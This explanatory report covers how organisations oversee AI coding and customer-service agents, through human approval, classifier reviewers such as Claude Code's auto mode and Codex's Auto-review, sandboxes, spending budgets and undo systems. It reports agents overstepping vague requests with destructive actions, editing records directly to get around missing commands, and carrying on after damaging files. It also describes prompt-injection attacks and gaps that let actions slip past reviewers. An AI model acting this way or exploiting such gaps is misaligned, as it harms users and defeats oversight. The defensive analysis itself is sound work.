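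People's attention is probably best spent on rare actions with serious consequences, such as exporting the customer list, though none of these studies tested that arrangement directly. A reviewer who sees one such request a week can spend several minutes on it and ask the department why it needs the data. Practitioners also report taking more care when the stakes are higher. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The researchers recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone, and that irreversible actions carry stronger warnings or need a second confirmation.

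Even when a screening system sends the right actions for review, people can still approve ones they should reject. In the model-screened group of Yan's study, the model sent all seven overreach actions to every participant, and participants approved them in 142 of 308 decisions. The prompts described each action but did not say that it went beyond the task. A screening system could show the reviewer why it stopped the action, though its explanation would have to be accurate.

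An organisation can test whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends mixing incorrect but harmless proposals into the queue and blocking them before they take effect, even if a reviewer approves them. It also suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or refuse a proposal. If approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the organisation says in its policy. One warning sign, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, is that review time falls while the approval rate stays the same.

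Telling reviewers what they missed may help too. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. They resolved 27.8% of hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, although practice may account for some of the gain.

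## Review of actions by a second AI model

A second AI model can review an agent's actions in place of a person. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to do this. In a test with planted dangerous commands, the classifier blocked far more of them than Anthropic's paid testers did. A classifier can interpret a vague request or an unfamiliar command, which written rules handle badly. But it makes mistakes that nobody can predict by reading its instructions.

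### One command in auto mode

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and copies may exist on the developer's machine and on the team's shared server. The agent first reads project files, which auto mode always allows because reading changes nothing. Auto mode also allows edits to files inside the project, because Anthropic did not want routine coding to wait for a check and developers can review the edits later in version control, the system that records changes to the code.

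The developer's own rules still apply, so a code formatter allowed by a rule runs without review. Auto mode sets aside rules that are too broad, such as one that allows everything run through Python.

The agent then writes a command to delete a group of branches from the team's server. No rule allows this, so the command goes to the classifier, as do web requests, calls to outside services and file changes elsewhere on the machine. In the first stage, the classifier is instructed to give an immediate yes or no and to block if in doubt. If it allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise, a second stage examines the same information and reasons step by step before deciding.

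Under its instructions, the classifier must judge what a command would do, however the agent has written it. If the agent had put the deletion in a script, the classifier would have to consider the script's contents. It compares the action with more than twenty rules against things like destroying data or weakening security, then with a short list of exceptions, and finally with what the user authorised. A vague request to clean up does not authorise a mass deletion on a shared server, because the developer may have meant only the local copies, so the classifier should refuse.

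When auto mode refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason and instructs it to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. For example, the agent might ask the developer which branches they meant. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands control back to the developer, or ends the session if the agent is running unattended.

The classifier also runs when an agent hands work to a sub-agent. Inside the sub-agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task would look authorised. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews all of the sub-agent's actions and attaches a warning to the result if it finds a problem.

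### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could write that "the user implicitly approved this earlier" and persuade the classifier to allow something it should block.

Auto mode also removes tool results from the classifier's input, since hostile instructions usually enter through them. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address and the agent tries to do so, the classifier receives the attempted upload but not the file's text. It can block the upload because the user never asked for it. The agent still reads the file, so a separate filter scans tool results first and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

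Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs, and the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's text and tool results. It missed the fewest harmful actions when it received only tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The design withholds some useful facts from the classifier. If an agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this in return for better protection against prompt injection. It has since given the classifier a few extra facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

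The classifier gives the user's instructions a lot of weight. In *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, researchers had Claude Code propose a series of test calls. Auto mode refused some of them when the instruction came from the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, but allowed every call when the same instruction came from the user. Auto mode therefore gives careless users little protection from their own requests. The main exception is sending code or secrets to outsiders, which Anthropic says the classifier should never approve, even on request.

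### Fewer interruptions, more misses

Two error rates describe a reviewer of this kind. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Anthropic measured both in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked, 10,000 real calls | Overeager actions missed, 52 real cases | Data thefts missed, 1,000 synthetic attempts |
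|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage alone would wrongly block about one in every 12 harmless calls. Adding the second stage reduces this to one in 250. The second stage examines only actions that the first has flagged, so it cannot catch a harmful action that the first allowed. The extra misses in the second row are therefore all harmful actions that the first stage blocked and the second released. Anthropic accepted these misses because constant refusals would have made long tasks impractical.

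The 17% is uncertain because it corresponds to only 9 misses out of 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30% (a 95% interval). The 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of cases, and Anthropic doesn't explain why.

The cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, so the classifier may perform worse on new ones.

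In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) doesn't clearly authorise the agent to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

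Retries increase the chance that a harmful action gets past the classifier. If an agent proposed three equally harmful actions and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through 43% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since the classifier may well refuse similar actions for the same reason.

### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

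In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 prompts about deleting branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how explicit the request is, how many items it could cover and how much damage a mistake could do.

In one case, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". Under fixed rules about the ticket number, owner and queue, the agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but must leave `job-dev-4812-s` alone. Across all the prompts, the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. A Claude model compared each with the rules, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

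| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that it did not check | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

Unchecked file edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. The simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the normal command for deleting an item, it edited the record directly, and auto mode allowed the edit without consulting the classifier.

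In an ordinary programming project, editing a file often has no outside effect until someone runs or deploys the code. The gap is more serious where project files control live systems, as they do for some teams that manage servers. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a later release, Claude Code 2.1.288, and reported that permitted file operations inside the working directory still skipped the classifier.

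The classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that it did check, a rate that file edits don't explain. One likely reason is that the test puts permitted and forbidden items side by side, and the facts that distinguish them may appear only in tool results, which the classifier doesn't receive. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier treats large operations as risky without checking that each target belongs to the user. It missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target, compared with 77.6% when the request was broadest, although the mix of tasks explains part of this difference.

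Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks, and do not consider the results contradictory. Anthropic's cases came from everyday work, whereas AmPermBench focuses on actions near the limit of what a user has authorised. Neither figure is a good estimate for a typical developer. Still, Anthropic gives deleting branches after a vague request as an example of what auto mode blocks, and the classifier missed 17 of 22 unsafe actions in AmPermBench's branch tasks.

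Auto mode's benefit in this test was small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. Ji and colleagues ran each prompt once, on one model, and their results apply to auto mode as it was in April 2026.

Other studies separate the agent's behaviour from the reviewer's judgement. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measures how often agents overstep on harmless tasks. When the researchers removed a statement of consent from otherwise matched tasks, Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The wording of a task can therefore affect how many harmful proposals a reviewer has to catch.

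*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether models can tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones, using pairs of cases that differ only in whether the user has authorised the action. In one set of 24 pairs, three models judged both cases correctly in 4, 23 and 20 pairs. Because results varied this much between models, an organisation that changes its reviewer model should repeat the test.

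### Codex and its sandbox

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands without review. It has to ask before doing anything outside the sandbox, such as using the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second agent can answer these requests instead of the user.

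In an example of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature, the reviewer only handles requests that would otherwise go to a person. If a user has turned approval requests off, the reviewer has nothing to review.

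In tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. People approve some things they shouldn't, so a few of the refusals in the remaining 0.9% may have been correct rather than false blocks. The reviewer also refused 99.3% of prompt-injection attempts to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the test included attempts to delete or tamper with data, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block.

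The sandbox handles most actions with little overhead, but the reviewer never receives the actions inside it. Codex's reviewer would therefore not have checked the file edits in AmPermBench either, if those files were in the designated folder. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage within the sandbox.

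*AuthorityLens* (2026), an analysis of authority in agent systems, reports that Codex's reviewer can run its own checks with read-only access. In principle, it could find out who owns a job before allowing Codex to cancel it, which Claude Code's classifier can't do. But a reviewer that reads files may read hostile instructions in them, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for withholding tool results from its classifier. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which Codex's reviewer approved commands it should have refused, though they do not say how attackers misled it.

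### Outside tests that Anthropic commissioned

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, on a two-week trial of auto mode. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

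Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks is better evidence, because Anthropic used the other set to improve the classifier. Anthropic does not report whether the stronger classifier also blocked more harmless actions.

Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each in Claude Code and Codex, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. No attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

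The test gives little information about which company has the better reviewer, because the Claude models resisted these attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did even without one. With no permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so Anthropic's auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Codex's reviewer had a much larger measured effect, cutting the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

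Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to all the tested models. It used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the protections built into the companies' browser tools. OpenAI had also updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later attacks on auto mode have succeeded, though only in small tests.

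### Language models in place of written rules

Claude Code and Codex use a model to review actions only after simpler rules or a sandbox have settled most cases. In *Agentic-ZTA*, Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) make language models the policy decision point for every request. They designed their system for a military network on which vehicles, sensors and command centres from several countries share data.

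A coordinating agent first consults specialist agents on matters such as identity, digital certificates and known threats. Any of these can refuse the request outright. If none does, further agents examine things like the condition of the device and the data policy. Each agent gives a trust score *s* and a confidence *c*, both between 0 and 1, and the system calculates a weighted average:

*T* = Σ*cs* / Σ*c*

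The system allows the request if *T* reaches the threshold for that part of the network. Suppose three agents give scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Then *T* = (0.90 + 0.72 + 0.12) / 2.0 = 0.87, which passes a threshold of 0.85. A simple average would fail, at 0.77. The third agent's low score has little effect because its confidence is also low, so the decision depends on how accurate the reported confidences are.

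In a test with 160 synthetic requests, the system was right 95.0% of the time. It allowed three requests it should have refused and refused five it should have allowed. An ordinary program that applied the same policies as fixed rules made no mistakes.

The program took 0.7 milliseconds to process a sample request, while the language models took between 46 and 134 seconds. The models ran on a computer without a graphics processor, which probably explains much of the delay, but they would still be hundreds of times slower than the program even if they ran a hundred times faster.

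Roy and colleagues argue that language models can deal with new threats without waiting for an administrator to write a rule. That may be true, but the requests in the test had familiar faults that suited fixed rules, such as failed logins and outdated software. The researchers also did not test prompt injection or other attacks on the models. On this evidence, an organisation should use ordinary code for any check it can write as a rule, and use the model only for requests that need interpretation.

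### Errors that agent and reviewer share

Agentic-ZTA divides its decisions between agents so that one compromised agent cannot grant access alone. But the agents all run on the same model, Llama 3.1, with different instructions and policy documents. If the model misunderstands a type of request, several agents may make the same mistake, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

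An agent and a reviewer from the same developer may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes ten harmful actions in a month. A reviewer that misses 6% of planted attacks should let through fewer than one of the ten on average. But if the agent proposed them because it misunderstood the user, and the reviewer misunderstands the user in the same way, the reviewer may miss half of them. The reviewer's miss rate on mistakes the agent really makes is therefore more relevant than its miss rate on planted attacks.

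Tests with planted actions can't measure how often a reviewer shares the agent's errors. The 1,000 synthetic examples of data theft, Apollo's attacks and the dangerous commands shown to paid testers did not arise from the agent's own errors. Anthropic's 52 examples of overeager actions did, and the classifier missed 17% of them, compared with 5.7% of the synthetic thefts. Shared errors could explain the gap, though theft may be easier to recognise than overeager behaviour. In AmPermBench, Ji and colleagues also used actions that the agent chose itself, and the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that Anthropic names for the classifier. They did not try a different reviewer, so their test can't show how many misses came from the shared model.

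Evidence from code review indirectly supports the same conclusion. Vaughan (2026), a blogger who writes about Codex, notes that Codex's reviewer comes from the same model family as the agent. He cites data suggesting that AI code reviewers from the same product as the coding agent make fewer comments than those from a different product. Fewer comments could mean that the reviewer missed faults, or that it raised fewer trivial objections.

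Both companies separate the two roles. The main agent has to finish its task, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations and tool results from its reviewer, a classifier, so it can't pick up errors from them. But both models read the user's message, so a phrase like "clean up the PR" could mislead both.

A reviewer from another developer might misread different things. This setup is technically possible, since *Shall We Approve?* ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier. The cleanest test would give the same real mistakes to reviewers from the agent's own developer and from another developer, then compare their miss rates. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI's researchers report running this test. Even an independent reviewer would lack information that the user never gave. When a request could mean either a harmless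 change or an irreversible one, the agent should ask the user which they meant.

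## Limits on a whole task: isolation, budgets and undo

An organisation can limit the damage an agent does without judging every action. The retailer can restrict what its agent can reach, cap the total it can spend or disclose, and keep a way to reverse changes. If the retailer can tolerate the worst outcome these limits allow, it no longer needs to authorise most actions within them individually.

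### Isolation

Isolation confines an agent to certain files, network addresses and credentials, usually by running it in a sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox in Claude Code. By default, a command can change files only in the folder where the agent is working. Its network traffic must pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, which connects only to approved sites and prompts the user to approve new ones. The operating system enforces these limits on every program the command starts. A filter that blocks the deletion command `rm` would miss the same deletion written in Python, but the sandbox blocks both if the agent isn't allowed to change the file.

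The file and network limits depend on each other. An agent under an attacker's control could send out any secrets it can read if the sandbox restricted only files. If the sandbox restricted only the network, the agent could alter system files to escape and then connect to anything.

Isolation can also keep credentials away from the agent. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the developer's real GitHub token stays outside the sandbox, and the agent gets a substitute that works only with a proxy. The proxy confirms that the agent is sending code to the permitted branch, then attaches the real token and forwards the request. Anthropic's reason, quoted by Willison (2026), is that nobody can steal a credential from the sandbox if the credential never enters it. In the PocketOS case, a sandbox without the file that held the token would have prevented the deletion.

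Companies that sell coding agents report that sandboxes reduce interruptions. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. In February 2026, Cursor reported that its sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. When they did stop, it was mostly to ask for approval to use the internet. Both companies measured their own products, and neither figure measures whether the agents did less harm.

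A sandbox does not protect what is inside it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with any network access can still leak data it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still damage the code. In Claude Code, the built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, while file tools and connected servers run directly on the user's machine. The retailer's agent has to email customers as part of its job, so isolation cannot block email without stopping that work, and it cannot recall a message the agent has already sent.

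Strict sandboxes also block legitimate work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes sandboxes that stopped agents from running tests, building software or using a graphics processor. Many products then offer to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers can lead users to turn the sandbox off. Isolation also failed in real incidents in 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures at security boundaries and along permitted network routes led Anthropic to revise its designs.

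### Forty refunds under the limit

Even a well-isolated customer-service agent must be able to reach the refund service. Suppose a hidden instruction in a customer's message leads the agent to refund £95 on each of 40 orders. The retailer's rule allows refunds of up to £100, so it would block a single refund of £3,800, but all 40 smaller refunds pass and the retailer loses the same amount.

The rule fails because it limits each amount *aᵢ* separately (*aᵢ* ≤ 100), while the loss is the sum Σ*aᵢ*. Lowering the limit doesn't solve this. With a limit of £50, the agent could reach the same total with 80 refunds of £47.50.

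A budget sets a limit on the sum. The retailer could keep the £100 rule and add a second one, written here in a simplified form of the policy language that Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, uses for money transfers:

```
deny refund when amount > 100;
deny refund when spent_last_24h + amount > 1000;
```

If the agent has issued no other refunds in the past 24 hours, the two rules give these results:

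| Refund | Total if every refund so far is paid | £100 limit per refund | £1,000 limit per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | £95 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10th | £950 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 11th | £1,045 | Allowed | Refused |
| 40th | £3,800 | Allowed | Refused |

The running total stops the agent after ten refunds, so the retailer loses £950 instead of £3,800. The refund service, or another component that every refund must pass through, has to keep the total. If the agent supplied the figure, a prompt injection could change it. The 24-hour window should also roll continuously, because if the total reset at midnight, the agent could issue ten refunds just before midnight and ten more just after.

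A budget sometimes needs to count records instead of money. The thieves who used Drift's tokens took Cloudflare's support cases in one bulk export, which a limit on the number of actions would have allowed. A limit on records would have been more useful. The retailer's agent needs only a few records to settle a complaint, so a limit of 200 a day would leave room for normal work and still stop the agent from exporting the whole customer list. A rate limit gives people time to notice a problem. At two refunds a minute, 40 refunds take 20 minutes, but if nobody is watching, the agent will still issue all 40.

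A budget blocks good refunds as well as bad ones. The first £950 has already gone to the wrong people, and the customer with the broken kettle now has to wait because her £60 refund would exceed the limit. A faulty batch of kettles could cause the same delay even if every refund were legitimate. The retailer can send refunds above the limit to a manager instead of refusing them, but the first ten would still go out without individual review. It can also change the limit when conditions change. In a market disruption, the trading agent that Shajari describes could be limited to smaller positions, to trades that a human approves, or to making recommendations.

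### Rules that remember earlier actions

A running total is the simplest policy with memory. Peng calls such policies stateful because they depend on facts that change as agents act, not only on the current request. A refund policy, for example, might depend on whether the retailer has already reimbursed an order, or on how many refunds the customer has had this month.

Memory also helps when the harm comes from a sequence of actions instead of their total. The retailer permits its agent to read customer records and to send emails, but the two together could disclose one customer's address to another. To prevent this, a stateful rule could allow the agent, once it has looked up an order, to email only the address on that order. The rule would also require a fresh session for the next customer, so that the agent no longer had the first customer's details. Forbidding all outside emails after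 the agent has read a customer record would be too strict, because the agent could never email an apology to a customer whose order it had looked up.

Even a simple total is harder to enforce when several agents work at once. Suppose the retailer's agents share the £1,000 budget and have already refunded £855. Two agents then each request a £95 refund at the same moment. Both checks read £855, calculate a new total of £950 and allow the refund. The retailer pays both, and the total reaches £1,045. Each decision was correct when the check made it, but the other refund changed the total before the money went out. Peng calls this stale authorisation.

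The simplest remedy is a lock that lets only one refund at a time go through checking and payment, but it makes even agents with separate budgets wait for each other. Peng's system, MasuGate, locks only what a decision depends on. The people who run the refund service declare which budgets each rule reads and each action changes. Refunds that share a budget go through checking and payment one at a time, while the others go ahead. Policy authors can then change the rules without rewriting the payment code.

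In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. A check written in Cedar, which received the total as a value in the request, let through about 81 on average, while MasuGate let through exactly 50. The error came from how the test connected Cedar to the database rather than from Cedar itself, since no policy language can keep a number current after the decision.

Peng also ran a scripted purchasing simulation, without a language model, in which 256 workflows shared budgets and stock. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 71.6 purchases on average, of which 59.0 were valid. Its own cost counter worked, but the team budgets and stock levels it relied on had changed by the time some purchases went through. MasuGate completed 70.6, all valid.

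Coordination takes time, so MasuGate handled 13% fewer transfers per second than a single lock on everything when the transfers were almost instantaneous. It was faster than the single lock when each transfer took ten milliseconds, handling 86.4 per second compared with 52.7. Both results come from a research prototype on one machine.

Human approval makes the problem harder because the budget can run out while a manager is deciding. MasuGate can recheck the budget after the manager approves, but it may then refuse a refund the manager has just allowed. It can also reserve the money when the request goes to the manager. Peng tested both approaches with 64 teams. A tenth of transfers waited one second for approval while others competed for the same budgets. Reservations kept every approval valid, but only 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished during that second. With rechecking, 18.0% finished,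 but every approval became invalid. Peng attributes the low completion rate with reservations to queues and database work in the prototype.

MasuGate's guarantee holds only if every change to a budget goes through MasuGate. If an employee issues refunds in another system, the total will be wrong. Many outside services also can't take part in a database transaction, and Peng leaves a method for handling them to future work.

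### One approval, one refund

A running total can also become uncertain when the agent uses an outside service. If the connection to the card processor drops during a refund, the retailer can't tell whether to count the money as spent, and leaving it out could let the agent exceed the budget. The retailer also can't safely retry the refund until it knows that the first attempt had no effect.

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) proposes a system in which each approval reserves one use of the permission. Just before sending the request, the system checks that the request still matches what the user approved. If the response is lost, the reservation stays in force while the system checks with the outside service what happened. It releases the reservation, or sends a single replacement request, only after the service has confirmed that the first attempt had no effect and has blocked it from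 taking effect later. Approving a refund can therefore produce at most one refund, even after a crash or a retry.

Tong and colleagues tested this in the test mode of Stripe, a payment company. All 210 trials ended as they had predicted. In another 30 trials, a confirmation and a cancellation of the same payment overlapped, and none produced a duplicate.

AID-Guard records what happened to each approval but does not keep a running total of spending. If a manager approved all 40 refunds of £95, AID-Guard would ensure that each was paid no more than once, but the retailer would still lose £3,800. To cap total spending as well, the retailer needs a budget, and should count any refund with an uncertain outcome as spent until the processor reports the result.

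The strictest version of AID-Guard allows only actions that exactly match a list approved in advance, and it reduced the completion of harmless tasks by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points. In a separate comparison, a looser version completed nine or ten more tasks than a strict one, and Tong and colleagues observed no unsafe effects in 864 runs. AID-Guard also needs an outside service that can look up and permanently cancel a request. Without one, it keeps the money reserved and never retries, so a customer whose refund failed would have to wait for someone to investigate.

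### What 290 reports of damaged files show

A budget limits how much harm an agent can do, while undo lets someone reverse the harm. Undo works best for changes to files, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the most detailed evidence of how often people lack it. The researchers collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The reports cover 13 products and exclude cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action.

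Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then used an agent to label the full set and reviewed its work. The collection shows how file damage happens, but it doesn't show how often, because people tend to post about dramatic losses.

Problems with user review were a factor in 105 reports, or 36%. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Some reports fall into both groups. The agent's model was a factor in 168 reports, and weaknesses in the surrounding software were a factor in 218.

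Many users could not get their files back. Of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack with a known outcome, 40% caused at least some permanent loss, 29% took a lot of effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. In 68% of cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

### Holding changes until the user accepts them

YoloFS is a Linux filesystem that sits between an agent and the user's files. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original unchanged. The agent continues with the changed version. At the end, the user sees a list of the changes and accepts or discards them. The agent cannot accept or discard changes itself.

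YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what that command changed. If a cleanup script has deleted the source code, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try another method. Once a command has read a password, nobody can undo that, so YoloFS asks the user before letting a command open a file outside the permitted folders. The prompt names the file, and the user's answer can apply to every later command that tries to open it.

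The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks and accepted the changes as normal in the other three. In one of those three, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which Claude Code took to be part of deployment. YoloFS still held those changes for the user to reject.

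The test does not show that users would have rejected them. A program simulated the user, and the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to notice. After a long session, a person might face hundreds of changed files and skim them as people skim approval prompts.

The researchers also ran 112 routine file tasks with several products:

| Product | Tasks completed | Prompts per task |
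|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex, with its sandbox | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's permission prompts without reducing the number of tasks it completed. Codex needed equally few prompts with a sandbox alone, though it made more tool calls because it often had to rerun commands outside the sandbox. The test program accepted every request and selected "don't ask again" where it could, so real users may see more prompts.

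YoloFS barely slowed ordinary file operations. In a test on the Linux kernel, saving more than 100,000 files at the end took an extra 3.5 seconds. YoloFS uses more storage because it copies existing files before the agent changes them and keeps earlier versions. Agents working at the same time get separate views of the files, so a person or another tool has to combine their changes afterwards.

### When undo is possible

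Developers already have a form of undo in version control systems such as Git, but these track only selected files and usually leave out large files and those containing passwords. An undo system also needs to keep its copies where the agent can't change them. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder called `.git`, which an agent can delete, so Zed, a code editor, blocks its agent from writing to that folder by default. At PocketOS, the deletion also erased the customer's own backups.

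Outside the filesystem, undo is often a delay, such as Railway's 48-hour window for reversing a volume deletion. Railway has to store the deleted data for those two days, and the delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. The PocketOS deletion was obvious by the next morning, but a customer might not miss a rarely used archive for months.

The retailer could apply the same idea to emails and refunds by holding them for an hour before they go out. Peng mentions Cordon, a system that keeps an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and validates them before release. A delay makes honest customers wait, and it offers little protection unless software or a person checks the outbox.

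Some harm cannot be undone. Secret leaks made up 17% of the harm and demonstrated attacks in the file study, and restoring a file does nothing about a copy that someone else already has. The retailer can replace a leaked password, but customers cannot easily change their home addresses, so the retailer has to protect the customer list by keeping it out of the agent's reach, limiting how many records the agent can read, or checking the export before it happens.

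## What a check costs and when it pays

If the retailer exports its customer list once a year, checking the export takes little effort. An agent may take hundreds of actions a day, almost all of them harmless, so checking every one takes more effort and rarely prevents harm. A check is worth making only if the harm it prevents outweighs the time, money and good work lost to it.

### Six kinds of cost

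The table converts the costs of checking 500 actions into dollars. The 0.4% rate of wrongly blocked actions comes from Anthropic's tests of auto mode. The other figures are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple, and no single check incurs all six costs.

| Cost | Assumption | 500 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | A model check costs $0.002 | $1.00 |
| Delay | A policy check takes 10 milliseconds, and the agent's time is worth $6 an hour | Less than $0.01 |
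| Reviewers' time | A person spends 20 seconds on each action and costs $60 an hour | $167 |
| Blocked work | The check blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, at $0.50 each | $1.00 |
| Outages | The check is down 0.1% of the time and fails closed, at $0.50 per blocked action | $0.25 |
| Upkeep of rules | An engineer who costs $60 an hour spends five hours a month on rules for 15,000 actions | $10 |

Five hundred policy checks take five seconds if each takes 10 milliseconds, roughly how long Faramesh's slower decisions took. Five hundred human reviews at 20 seconds each take 2 hours 47 minutes, about a third of a working day.

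The reviewer may also be busy when a request arrives. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information itself or ask a person. Asking costs a fee, *η*, for the answer, plus *w* for each period the agent waits. If *a* is the chance of getting an answer in any one period, the average wait is 1/*a* periods and the average total cost is *η* + *w*/*a*. For example, if a manager has a one in ten chance of answering in any given minute, the agent waits ten minutes on average. At $6 an hour, that wait costs $1, three times as much as the manager's 20 seconds. If the agent can't continue without the information, the cheapest policy in the model is to search first and ask only after a set number of failed attempts.

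Blocked work is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on any bill. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer's engineering team reports that about 10% of its session transcripts contained a refusal by auto mode. This figure doesn't separate correct refusals from mistakes, though Anthropic presents it as a sign that the classifier is doing useful work. If the classifier checked 26 harmless actions in a typical session and wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, mistakes alone would produce the 10% figure.

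Some checks cause an agent to fail whole tasks. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) offers a way to price these failures when comparing two versions of the software around a model. It adds the value of any extra completed tasks to the losses avoided from tasks that only appeared complete, then subtracts the extra running cost. PORTICO, the monitor that withdraws permissions when their purpose ends, reduced completed coding runs from 180 to 161 out of 185. If each completed run is worth $10, PORTICO loses about $1.03 per run and would have to prevent at least that much harm per run to be worth using.

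The more actions a set of rules covers, the less it costs per action to write and maintain. Five hours of upkeep costs two cents per action if the rules cover 15,000 actions a month, but only a fifth of a cent if they cover 150,000. Maintaining a policy engine may therefore be expensive for a company with one small agent, even though running it costs almost nothing.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an action has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*. With no check, the expected loss is *pL*.

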